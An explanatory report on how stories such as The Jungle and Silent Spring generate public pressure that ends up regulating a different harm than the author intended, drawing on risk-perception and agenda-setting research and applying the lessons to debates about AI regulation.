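# How narratives misdirect public pressure on technology risks, with lessons for AI

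## How a story becomes pressure for a rule, and where it can go astray

Governments often regulate a technology after a novel, a film or news reports have alarmed the public about it, but the law does not always address the danger the author had in mind. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) about the lives of packinghouse workers, but Congress responded with laws about meat. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring* (1962) about chemical pesticides in general, but the rule people associate with it is the ban on one of them, DDT. Stories about artificial intelligence (AI) now range from films about killer robots to reports of teenagers who confided in chatbots, and legislators have acted on some and not others.

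This report uses four terms to describe such cases. The *intended harm* is the danger a story's author set out to expose, as the work or the author's statements show. The *public focus* is the danger that readers, viewers, reporters and politicians took from the story. The *regulated harm* is the danger the resulting law or policy addresses. *Misdirection* occurs when a story creates pressure for action but the regulated harm differs from the intended harm. The term doesn't cover stories that fail to create any pressure.

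*Disproportion* is pressure or regulation that is out of line with the size of a harm, whatever the author intended. Authors can be wrong about what matters most, so a law may miss the harm an author had in mind but address a bigger one, or it may address the author's concern at great expense and with very little benefit. A *neglected harm* is a danger that is supported by evidence but gets little or no binding regulation.

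### An invented case

Suppose a former nurse publishes a novel, *Sixty Beds*, about a chain of care homes that has replaced most of its night staff with sensor mattresses. Each mattress measures pulse and movement, warms the sleeper, and rings a phone when a reading looks wrong. One carer holds the phone for sixty residents. The novelist wants readers to see the harm that understaffing does. Residents fall and nobody finds them until morning, or they go thirsty and call out for hours. In chapter nine, though, a mattress overheats and burns a woman named Edith.

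A story becomes a rule by way of attention, demand and an available remedy, and the harm people focus on can change at each stage. At the first stage, attention, reviewers quote chapter nine because it is short and includes a name and an injury. Three hundred pages of slow neglect are much harder to retell. People who finish the book may fully understand the staffing problem, but most of those who talk about the book have not read it, and by the end of the month the public is focused on burning mattresses.

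Somebody then has to turn the attention into a demand. Reporters ring hospitals to ask about mattress burns, but not about falls, and find four burns in ten years. Relatives of residents start a campaign with the slogan "Safe beds", which is short enough for a placard. If a nurses' union had acted quickly, it could have steered the demand back towards staffing at this point.

The minister wants to act before the summer recess and asks officials what they have ready. They have a three-year-old draft standard for wiring in heated medical equipment, which no previous minister had a reason to take up. They have nothing on night staffing, and the finance ministry has already told everyone what a minimum staffing ratio would cost, so the minister chooses the wiring standard.

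Finally, the large manufacturers, whose new mattresses already pass, support the bill and ask for an exemption for beds already in use. Parliament agrees. The law now covers only burns from new heated mattresses, so it would not have applied to Edith's old one. The homes still have one carer for sixty residents. Nobody lied along the way, and each person acted fairly reasonably.

### What sticks in readers' minds

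Psychologists have mostly studied the step from story to attention. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. It usually works well because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, and people gauge their own recall accurately. In one study, 42 people had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make out of nine letters in two minutes. Across sixteen such puzzles, the guesses correlated at 0.96 with the number people could produce.

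People misjudge how common something is when examples come to mind easily for reasons other than frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with K are easier to think of, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Paying people for accuracy in a variant of the task did not change the results. In another study, people estimated how many different committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. There are 45 possible committees of two and also 45 of eight, because each choice of two people leaves a group of eight. But small committees are easier to picture, and people gave lower estimates for larger committees.

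The heuristic implies that readers of *Sixty Beds* will overestimate how often mattresses burn people, and that the more vivid the scene, the larger the error will be, whatever the true count. People's real estimates of risk show a similar bias. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, cite findings that people underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma, which get little publicity, and grossly overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They give the example of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, whose story leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They advocate public mobilisation and see this effect as an opening to make AI a political issue.

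People judge a danger by more than how often it happens. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, including whether those exposed chose the risk, whether they could control it, whether it might kill many at once, and how new it was. Factor analysis, which reduces many correlated ratings to a few underlying ones, gave two main dimensions. These were dread, which covers the uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, and unfamiliarity, which covers the new, invisible and poorly understood. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it, while experts' judgments followed expected deaths much more closely. Mattress burns score high on both dimensions because residents did not choose the machine and few people know how it works, whereas falls are familiar.

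Edith's story may also draw on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to do more for one known person than for a larger number of anonymous ones. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid participants five dollars for a survey and invited them to give some of it to charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about hunger and $1.43 for those who read both. A novelist who adds the figures on falls to Edith's story might therefore weaken it. However, a 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only about 0.05, and when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment in 2023, they found no effect. Both experiments also measured donations to charity, and the results may not carry over to passing a law.

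### How alarm spreads and changes

One reader's memory cannot explain why a whole country pictures the same mattress, but what people pick up from each other might. Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, describe an *availability cascade*, a chain reaction in which a perception seems more plausible simply because more people voice it. An informational cascade feeds it when people who know little about a danger treat other people's beliefs as evidence. A reputational cascade also feeds it, as people go along with a view they may privately doubt because they want approval or fear blame.

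Economists, notably Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in 1992, had already modelled the informational part, and the main idea needs only arithmetic. Suppose people decide one after another whether a mattress is dangerous. Each has a private clue that is right 60 percent of the time, can see what everyone earlier decided, and follows the private clue when the evidence is tied. If the first two people both decide "dangerous", the third should agree even with a clue that points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their decisions add no information. If the mattress is safe, the chance that the first two people are both wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, and a thousand people may then call it dangerous because of two wrong clues.

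Kuran and Sunstein illustrate the reputational part with TWA Flight 800, which crashed in 1996 with 230 people on board. They see signs that officials did not believe terrorists had attacked the plane but publicly treated the idea as serious because denying it would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed new safeguards against terrorism within 45 days. Most of them soon took effect, at a direct cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year. Investigators later traced the crash to a fuel tank explosion.

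Kuran and Sunstein's longest case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls beside a disused waterway that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident, read alarming stories in the local newspaper. She organised her neighbours and kept the place on national television, once by taking coffins to the state capitol. Kuran and Sunstein call people who do this *availability entrepreneurs*. In 1980 somebody leaked a study of chromosome damage before peer review, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page; reviewers later discredited it. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein regard the danger to residents as unproven, and contrast the spending with the roughly 400,000 Americans who died each year from tobacco. They add that a reader who thinks one of their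 cases deserved its response is disputing only that example. This is fair, but the theory has a limit. A cascade can spread a true alarm as easily as a false one, so finding a cascade does not settle whether the response was out of proportion.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, offer a broader framework that borrows terms from electronics. An event sends out signals, and "amplification stations" (scientists, agencies, reporters, activists, groups of friends) strengthen some, weaken others and add their own. Kasperson and colleagues expect a message to gain force from heavy coverage, disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and loaded symbols. The effects then spread outwards. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin, worldwide sales of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, including sales by French producers who had at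 first celebrated.

Stations can also turn a signal down, which they call attenuation. Their examples are radon in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt, so the framework predicts neglected harms as well as scares. They also point out that the filtering can begin before the public hears anything. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain that also came out of car exhausts. Because worry about food and groundwater was high, the agency concentrated on those, though it knew that leaded petrol was a significant source of exposure. From the start, politicians, reporters and the public heard about cancer from food and water, but nothing about exposure through the air.

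In a 2015 laboratory experiment described by Jagiello and Hills (2018), Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues passed a message about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, along chains of ten people and saw the risk amplify. The messages grew shorter and less accurate, and they differed more and more between chains. People passed on their sense of the danger much better than the facts. A campaign that came out of such a process could keep the original alarm but direct it at a different problem.

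### Which remedy is ready

None of this explains why the minister took up wiring, but political science can help. John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and came to think that problems and solutions develop separately. Problems come and go with events. Specialists refine solutions for years while they wait for a problem to attach them to. Politics, meaning elections and the public mood, changes on its own schedule. A *policy window* is the short period when all three line up, and whoever has a finished proposal then gets to use it. If he is right, the harm that gets regulated in *Sixty Beds* will be the one that the oldest usable draft happens to address.

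Thomas Birkland studied what opens the window. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms one place or group and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they had much more effect where an organised group was ready to use them. A novel is not a focusing event by this definition, because its publication does no harm. A story would probably work best alongside a real accident, by giving people a way to interpret it. In the invented case, the four real burns serve as that accident.

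Public pressure works through *salience*, which is how high the public ranks an issue among its concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues stress that elites and institutions mostly settle the outcome when salience is low. High salience forces politicians to act, but leaves them a good deal of freedom in choosing what to do.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, has described a slower influence, which she calls *sociotechnical imaginaries*. These are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about. On this view, a culture has partly chosen the remedy before anyone writes a novel about the problem. A government that already expects better machines to solve the problems of old age will interpret any scandal about care homes as a demand for better machines.

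Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply Jasanoff's idea to AI. They took one manifesto from each of three camps and compared how the texts picture the future, society, science and human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns of *existential risk*, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the real danger lies in slowing technology down. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) puts *immediate harms* first, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fake sexual images or bad advice. (Critics with similar concerns often hold the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that attention to AI's possible catastrophic risks reduces attention to its present harms.)

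Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless their own remedy prevails: a global off switch for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and community control for DAIR. They see the same thinking in law, for example in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk classes in advance, and in President Biden's 2023 order, which used 10^26 computing operations as a threshold for regulation. But they say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and they offer no evidence on it. They examined one text per camp and show only a resemblance between stories and laws, which could have several causes.

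### Where the theories disagree

All these accounts can explain, after the fact, why the mattress drew more public pressure than the falls, but they differ in what else we should find in the records.

The easiest check is to compare dates. If Kingdon is right about where rules come from, the text of the rule, or something close to it, should be older than the story. If the story's vividness determines which rule is chosen, the drafts should come after the story and follow its scenes. The evidence from Love Canal is mixed. The EPA was already working on a law about abandoned waste before the publicity of 1978, yet Kuran and Sunstein judge the publicity "crucial" to its passage. Private papers can help distinguish the two kinds of cascade. They should show that officials sincerely believed in the danger if the cascade was informational, and include memos full of doubts that nobody voiced in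 public if it was reputational.

Dread and availability predict different levels of public demand for rules on AI extinction risk. Human extinction is about as catastrophic, uncontrollable and unfamiliar as a danger can be, so on Slovic's dimensions it ought to produce strong demand. It also has no identifiable victims and no past cases to recall, so availability and the identifiable victim effect suggest weak demand. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and to children mobilised people most, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. This slightly favours availability and the identifiable victim effect. However, the researchers recommend campaigning on the risks that did best, so they may not be neutral, and responses to test messages may not predict votes or laws. Respondents may also have thought extinction unlikely, in which case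 the messages about it would have caused little dread.

Slovic's approach implies that the qualities of a hazard largely determine how people react to it. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, mostly from a single decade, offers some support. It found that amplification did much to shape the events' social and economic impact, and that it varied systematically with the characteristics of the risks. Kuran and Sunstein give chance a larger role. They argue that the same facts can support very different settled beliefs depending on which cascade starts, and cite nuclear power, which is widely accepted in France and widely feared in the United States. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992), in *The social amplification of risk*, object that the psychological studies leave out social and cultural variation and do not explain why people attend to some characteristics of a risk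 and ignore others. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, argue against Sunstein that people believe in the dangers that fit their idea of a good society. If so, *Sixty Beds* should split its readers along familiar political lines, whereas a national cascade would bring them together. Polls can distinguish the two outcomes if they were taken at the time.

Researchers disagree most deeply about what counts as a mistake. Kuran and Sunstein describe "mass delusions" and judge them against scientific estimates of harm. Kasperson and colleagues reject the distinction between "true" and "distorted" risk, because public trust, fairness and fear are part of what a hazard does to a society. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania supports their view, since it cost the nuclear industry an enormous amount even though the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone.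 But if the public's reaction helps to define the size of the risk, hardly any reaction can be too large or too small. Anyone who calls a reaction disproportionate needs to compare it with a separate measure, such as deaths, injuries or money, and should say which one they are using.

### Why a miss can still be good policy

If, in the invented case, mattresses burn three residents a year and unattended falls kill four hundred, the bed law is misdirected, and if it costs enough, it is also disproportionate. If the numbers were reversed, the law would still be misdirected, but Parliament would have addressed the bigger danger by accident, and the novelist would have done more good than planned.

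A year's political attention may be better used on a modest harm with a cheap, effective remedy than on a large harm that nobody knows how to fix. New institutions also tend to expand beyond their original purpose. An inspector who visits a care home at night to check the wiring, for example, may notice that no staff are on the corridor. Even Kuran and Sunstein, who criticize scares, grant that availability campaigns often do good by prompting debate on long-neglected problems.

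But a rule can also create new dangers. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the security measures added after Flight 800 made flying slower and more expensive, which probably led some travellers to drive instead, and driving is more dangerous than flying. In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) turns this into a general objection to the precautionary principle, the advice to guard against harm even when the evidence is uncertain. He argues that every option carries risks, so the principle seems to favour one option only because one risk stands out, often because it comes easily to mind.

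A rule may also end discussion of the wider problem. In *part-for-whole substitution*, one vivid example comes to stand for a whole class of dangers, so acting on the example looks like solving the problem. Historians call this synecdoche, and DDT is the usual case. Once the bed law has passed, the minister can tell voters that the government has dealt with the care homes, and the next person to propose a staffing ratio will have a harder time than the last.

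### Four conditions for calling a case misdirection

Stories about misfiring books are fun to repeat, and people repeat them loosely. A claim of misdirection should meet four conditions.

1. The author's intent is on record, in the work itself or in letters, interviews and prefaces. Statements from before the law count for more than later ones, since authors are apt to revise their aims once a law has made them famous for something else.
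2. There is evidence of what the public took from the story, such as reviews, letters to officials, polls or testimony at hearings. One politician's witty remark is thin evidence about the public.
3. The rule matches the reaction. This means reading the provisions and not just the title, because, as with the exemption for old mattresses, the last round of bargaining can change which harm a law covers.
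4. There is evidence that the rule would not have come anyway. Good evidence would be a bill that had stalled for years and passed soon after the story appeared, accounts from the time by people who changed their votes, or a similar country that lacked the story and did not pass the law.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, and most anecdotes don't address it. A case that meets only the first three may be a coincidence, or the story may have only given its name to a law that was already coming. Often a story explains only part of what happened. At Love Canal, publicity seems to explain why Congress acted in 1980, but not why the EPA already had a draft. *Sixty Beds* would meet the condition on timing, since the wiring standard had gone untouched for three years.

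The condition also tends to miss slow influence. A film that changes what a generation of officials takes for granted leaves no stalled bill, so imaginaries of the kind Jasanoff describes will nearly always fail the condition, even where they mattered. The way cases reach the history books creates the opposite bias. A novel that led to the wrong law makes a better anecdote than one that led to the law its author wanted, so it is more likely to be recorded. Famous misfires, however well documented, therefore cannot show how often stories misfire. Finding that out would require comparing them with stories whose authors got what they asked for, and with alarming stories after which no government acted.

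## The Jungle: a novel about workers and a law about meat

In the summer of 1904, Chicago's meatpacking companies defeated a strike by their workers. Fred Warren edited *Appeal to Reason*, a socialist weekly that had followed the strike, and he had just read a Civil War novel by Upton Sinclair, a 25-year-old member of the Socialist Party. Warren suggested that Sinclair turn from the slavery of the previous century to the "wage slavery" of his own, and paid $500 in advance for the right to print the new novel in instalments. *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle* (Wade, 1991) reconstructs what followed. Sinclair reached Chicago in October and told Ernest Poole, a journalist who had been the strikers' press agent, that he had come to write the *Uncle Tom's Cabin* of the labour movement.

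Sinclair lived near the stockyards for seven weeks, according to an essay by another historian, Pacyga, also titled *The Jungle*. Sinclair later claimed to have gone through the plants "again and again", but in 1906 he told an interviewer that he had made three visits, one of them the ordinary guided tour. He filled in the rest from conversations with workers and from a fiery pamphlet by a local socialist. He also got to know Adolphe Smith, a correspondent for the British medical journal *The Lancet*, who suspected that the packinghouses were spreading tuberculosis through their meat. Smith's articles came out while Sinclair was writing, and Wade thinks they influenced what the novel says about the plants.

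### What the book is about

The novel follows Jurgis Rudkus, a strong young Lithuanian who brings his family to Chicago and finds work in a packinghouse. Within about four years his father has died of tuberculosis and his small son has drowned in a ditch. His wife's boss forces her into prostitution, and she later dies in childbirth. Jurgis goes to jail, helps break a strike, and finds socialism, which the closing chapters explain at length. Sinclair (1906) dedicated the book "to the workingmen of America". The passages about rotten meat, poisoned rats and men who fell into the lard vats are mostly in two of the 31 chapters.

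Sinclair stated his aim in March 1905, well before the meat law passed. He told readers of *Appeal to Reason* that he wanted even "the dullest reader" to see the family's ruin as the inevitable result of an economic system. But he was also more aware of the meat's appeal than he later suggested. That September, while trying to interest the publisher Macmillan, he assured the firm that the "spoiled meat sensations" would make the book a success.

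Five publishers refused the manuscript as it stood. Doubleday, Page and Company accepted it after sending its own investigator to the stockyards, according to the magazine *Toward Freedom*, and Sinclair cut nearly a third of the text. *The Jungle* came out on February 26, 1906.

### The spring of 1906

Doubleday's publicist, Isaac Marcosson, gave newspapers advance excerpts and commissioned three articles about the stockyards for the firm's magazine, two of them on government meat inspection. Many Americans were ready to believe the worst about the meatpackers. After the war with Spain in 1898, General Nelson Miles had accused the packers of sending the troops "embalmed beef". Two official inquiries cleared the meat and attributed most of the sickness to dirty water, but people continued to believe the accusation.

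By one estimate, more than a million people had read the novel by the end of the year, and meat sales fell. The author helped keep attention on the meat. In May he told the *New York Times* what he expected a government report to reveal, including lard made from hogs that had died of cholera.

President Theodore Roosevelt, who had received advance copies, first asked the Department of Agriculture to investigate. Its committee visited 21 plants in March and found good, fair and bad conditions, sometimes in the same room. It called Sinclair's story about poisoned rats a "deliberate misrepresentation of fact". Roosevelt wanted a clearer answer and sent two men from outside the department, the labour commissioner Charles Neill and the social reformer James Bronson Reynolds.

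In *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, Reynolds and Neill (1906) reported only what they had seen themselves during two and a half weeks of visits. They watched workers shovel meat off filthy wooden floors. They saw a freshly cleaned hog carcass fall from its rail and slide part way into a men's privy, and two employees hang it up with the others without washing it. They also found that labels on canned meat misled buyers by stating that inspectors had examined the contents under an act of Congress. The inspectors had examined only the live animal and the carcass, and knew nothing about what went into the can.

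The report also has a section on the workers. Women stood on wet floors in rooms at 38°F, and girls of 16 to 18 were on their feet for ten hours a day. The male labourers had nowhere to eat. Physicians told the investigators that tuberculosis was unusually common in the yards, but the same sentence goes on to describe the sick men spitting on floors from which others later shovelled up scraps of meat, so even this passage ends with the harm to consumers. Reynolds and Neill wrote that the national government would have to protect the workers' health as well as the food. Their findings still included the labour problem after the novel's publicity and two and a half weeks of investigation, but their recommendations left it out. All five of their proposals for legislation were about animals, meat, labels or the cleanliness of buildings, and none dealt with hours, pay, injuries or cold.

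### Who would pay for the inspectors

Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana had already drafted a meat inspection bill, and the Senate passed it in May. When the House resisted, Roosevelt sent the House the report on June 4 and asked for inspection "from the hoof to the can". He wanted the packers to pay through a fee on each animal, which he said would never exceed eight cents. He argued that if the money came from the Treasury instead, Congress could quietly underfund the inspectors once the public lost interest.

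The packers fought the fee. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) describes how their allies on the House agriculture committee rewrote the bill and held hearings on it. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers, did not object to as many inspectors as the government liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". The Senate gave way in late June, and Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act on June 30.

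The act required federal inspectors to examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards, and to follow the meat through canning and processing. It let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules for the plants and barred uninspected meat from interstate and foreign trade. Taxpayers paid for the inspections through a permanent appropriation of $3 million a year, about three and a half cents for each American. The permanent funding partly answered Roosevelt's worry. The packers also got rid of a requirement to print the date on cans.

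On the same day Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which banned adulterated or falsely labelled food and drugs from interstate trade.

### What the workers got

Neither law mentioned wages, hours or injuries. The sanitary rules did give some packinghouse workers better light, cleaner toilets and somewhere to wash, because dirty hands spoil meat. But inspection rules under the Meat Inspection Act later barred people with tuberculosis from handling meat, which protected customers but put sick workers out of a job.

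Workers gained protections slowly, and mostly for reasons other than the novel. Illinois passed a general factory law in 1909 that covered ventilation and toilets, and the novel may have helped it pass. The state's first workers' compensation law followed in 1911, after a fire at the Cherry coal mine had killed 259 people. Packinghouse workers won the eight-hour day in 1918, when a union was threatening to strike during the First World War and the government, which needed the meat, appointed a judge to settle the dispute. The union lost a strike in the winter of 1921–22 and collapsed. Packinghouse workers formed a lasting union only after the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected the right to organise. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a federal minimum wage and overtime pay, but Congress did not pass a general workplace safety law until 1970, two years after Sinclair's death.

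Sinclair was unhappy with the result from the start. In *What Life Means To Me*, an essay for *Cosmopolitan* in October 1906, he described the "proletarian writer" as one who writes to get his comrades to safety. He wrote that he had aimed at the public's heart "and by accident I hit it in the stomach". He also had little faith in the remedy. In the novel, he says that the government had appointed its existing inspectors at the packers' request, and he was frustrated that the new law left taxpayers with the bill. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hearts and Stomachs* (2020) quotes him in 1932 as saying that the idea that he had improved the meat supply was "mostly delusion", and that nobody even pretended he had helped the workers.

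### Did the novel cause the laws?

The familiar version of the story credits *The Jungle* with both acts, but the evidence for the two is very different.

Members of Congress had been proposing pure food bills since 1879. Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist, had campaigned for one for years and had fed preservatives to young volunteers, the "Poison Squad", to test the effects. The Senate passed its bill, which later became law, on February 21, 1906, five days before the novel appeared in bookshops. The House did not vote until late June, when the meat scandal was at its height, so the scandal may well have hurried the bill along, but it can't have done much more than that.

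Federal meat inspection also predated the novel. Several European countries had banned American pork around 1880 over fears of disease, and meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million a year later. Congress responded in 1891 with a law that put inspectors into the larger packinghouses. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the 1891 law partly to local slaughterhouses and farmers who feared the big Chicago firms.

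The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers wanted both the 1891 and the 1906 laws, because a government stamp reassured foreign buyers and the cost of compliance would hurt small competitors. If he was right, the novel gave the packers a pretext for a law they already wanted. Others, including James Harvey Young in *Pure Food* (1989), read the 1906 act mainly as a measure to protect the public.

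Newman agrees with Kolko that the law ended up favouring big firms. He cites a fall in the number of interstate packers from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, a figure that seems to come from the industry's trade press. But he rejects Kolko's account of how the law came about, though as a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute he might be expected to accept it. He argues that the packers never campaigned for the law in 1906. In his account, they were losing sales and faced a hostile bill, so they lobbied to make it cheaper for themselves and to bring their smaller rivals under it.

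This account fits the record better than Kolko's. A company can profit from a law it did not ask for, so the packers' later gains are weak evidence of what they wanted in the spring of 1906. They spent June trying to rewrite Beveridge's bill, which is better evidence. They did like having inspectors, as long as they didn't have to pay for them. That helps explain why the House settled so quickly once the fee was gone, but not why there was a bill at all.

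The novel is still the best explanation for why wider inspection came in 1906. The Department of Agriculture had complained for years that it had too few inspectors, but Congress had not given it enough. Roosevelt ordered the investigations because of the book, and Beveridge's bill came within three months of publication. Pressure from foreign buyers might eventually have widened inspection, as it had in 1891, but nothing suggests it was about to do so in 1906.

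### Why meat and not labour

Nearly every reader of *The Jungle* ate meat, but very few worked in a packinghouse. Someone who finished chapter fourteen had a personal and immediate reason to want something done. The same reader had to care about recent immigrants in one district of Chicago to act on the rest of the book, and perhaps to accept that capitalism was at fault. In *The Brass Check* (1919), Sinclair wrote bitterly that he had become a celebrity "simply because the public did not want to eat tubercular beef".

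The workers also had nobody who could redirect the uproar. According to the Constitutional Rights Foundation, the companies had broken both the strike and the union by bringing in replacements. Foreign governments, rival butchers and the department's own veterinarians all had reasons to keep talking about diseased meat.

However, the available remedy may matter more than self-interest. Congress already had an 1891 meat inspection law, a bureau to run it and inspectors in the buildings, so it only had to extend their work from the killing floor to the canning room. It had almost nothing like this for labour. Judges at the time held that the federal government could regulate goods that crossed state lines but not the conditions in which people made them, and they often struck down state labour laws too. Illinois limited women's factory work to eight hours a day in 1893, but its supreme court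 struck down the limit in 1895. In 1905 the US Supreme Court threw out New York's ten-hour limit for bakers.

Beveridge came close to testing this in December 1906, six months after the meat law passed, when he proposed using the same power over interstate trade to keep out goods made with child labour. The sponsor and the legal device were the same, but this time the beneficiaries were workers. The bill failed. Congress passed a similar one in 1916, and the Supreme Court struck it down two years later. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 1906 bill had no bestseller behind it and many more employers stood to lose. But it suggests that even if Jurgis's suffering had moved the public, they would have struggled to get a federal law protecting workers like him.

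### Does the case qualify?

The Meat Inspection Act meets the four conditions for misdirection. Sinclair's aim is on record from 1905. Falling meat sales and the press coverage show what the public took from the book, and the act's provisions closely match that alarm. There is also reasonably good evidence that the act would not have come anyway, at least not when it did, which is the condition most anecdotes fail. The Pure Food and Drug Act doesn't meet that condition, so it should be left out of the story or described only as a law that the scandal helped to pass.

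It is much harder to say whether Congress also missed the larger harm, because nobody in 1906 kept reliable national counts of people made ill by bad meat or hurt in packinghouses. Wiley had tested packinghouse products a few years earlier and found little wrong with them, and Reynolds and Neill told the House committee that their criticisms applied only to canned and preserved meat. But Wade argues that Sinclair exaggerated the workers' misery as well. Studies from the time found labourers who saved money and moved up to better jobs, and the union's journal called the novel "greatly overdrawn". Her evidence is better on wages and housing than on injuries and disease, however, and Reynolds and Neill saw the cold rooms and wet floors themselves.

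The charge that the law was disproportionate depends mostly on its cost. The inspectors cost little, but the industry claimed that compliance added three to five cents to a pound of meat, roughly a quarter of the price. That would have been a heavy burden on poor families, including those in the stockyards. However, the packers had a strong incentive to blame the government for high prices, and cattle were also in short supply in those years.

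## Silent Spring: a book about pesticides and a ban on DDT

Rachel Carson got part of what she wanted from the law, unlike Upton Sinclair. She was a marine biologist who had edited publications for the US Fish and Wildlife Service and written best-selling books about the sea. In 1945 she tried and failed to interest *Reader's Digest* in the environmental damage caused by DDT, then a new insecticide. She returned to the subject in 1958, after a friend wrote to her about birds that had died during aerial spraying. *The New Yorker* serialized *Silent Spring* in June 1962, and it came out as a book that September. Carson died in 1964, eight years before the ban on DDT.

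DDT was only one of hundreds of chemicals on the market. The historian Frederick Rowe Davis points out in *Pesticides and the perils of synecdoche in the history of science* (2019) that Carson wanted people to use less of every chemical insecticide but did not want to abolish them. In *Silent Spring*, she objected that the government let people spread poisons before anyone knew the long-term consequences, and she recommended alternatives such as bringing in a pest's natural enemies.

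In *Elixirs of Death*, the third chapter, Carson sorted most modern insecticides into chlorinated hydrocarbons, such as DDT, and organic phosphorus insecticides (now usually called organophosphates), such as malathion and parathion. She considered parathion one of the most dangerous chemicals in use. She described a chemist who swallowed a tiny amount to find out how poisonous it was and became paralysed before he could reach the antidote beside him. She also reported that eleven of thirty men picking oranges fell violently ill in a grove sprayed with parathion two and a half weeks earlier.

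### How the two families differ

DDT breaks down very slowly and dissolves in fat, so animals store it and pass it on to whatever eats them. Buckley's *Environmental Effects of DDT* gives the example of Clear Lake, California, where people used DDD, a close relative of DDT, to control gnats. The water at first contained 0.02 parts per million of DDD. Concentrations reached 10 parts per million in plankton, 2,690 in the fat of predatory fish, and 2,134 in the fat of grebes, which ate the fish. In birds, DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, interferes with the gland that supplies calcium to the eggshell, so the shells are thin and break in the nest.

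Organophosphates act much faster. They block an enzyme that clears away a nerve signal, as Snopes' *Why California Is Banning Chlorpyrifos, A Widely-Used Pesticide* (2020) explains. Without the enzyme, the nerves keep firing, and the victim may drool, convulse and suffocate. About 5 milligrams of parathion per kilogram of body weight kills half of a group of rats, whereas Buckley puts the figure for DDT at 800. But many organophosphates break down within days or weeks, so they seldom build up in food chains. Toxicity also varies within each family, and malathion, another organophosphate, is much less poisonous to people than parathion.

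DDT did most of its damage over years, mainly to wildlife and often far from the field, while parathion mainly endangered people who were in the field or orchard the month it was sprayed.

### From the book to the ban

American use of DDT peaked at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before *Silent Spring*. The Department of Agriculture had started to phase it out of its own spraying programmes in 1958. After the book appeared, President Kennedy asked his science advisers to study pesticides. Their report of May 1963 recommended an orderly end to the use of DDT, and three more government reports did the same by the end of 1969, according to the EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975).

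Congress held long hearings but made only minor changes to the law. Davis (2014), in *Banned*, found that witnesses of every kind, including chemical companies' own scientists, acknowledged to legislators that organophosphates other than malathion were more dangerous to people than DDT.

Lawsuits helped bring about the ban. Scientists on Long Island sued over DDT with evidence that ospreys there were failing to breed and that their unhatched eggs contained high levels of it. They founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which sued over DDT in one state after another. In January 1971 a federal court ordered the newly created EPA to start cancelling the remaining uses. A seven-month hearing with 125 expert witnesses followed. On June 14, 1972, the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, banned nearly all use on crops from the end of that year. He cited DDT's persistence, its build-up in food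 chains and its toxic effects, and judged that farmers had less harmful substitutes. The EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) announced exemptions for public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports.

In his findings, Ruckelshaus identified methyl parathion, a close relative of parathion, as the main substitute for DDT and stated that it was dangerous to the people who used it. He delayed the ban for six months partly so that officials could teach farmers to handle the substitutes, in a programme called Project Safeguard.

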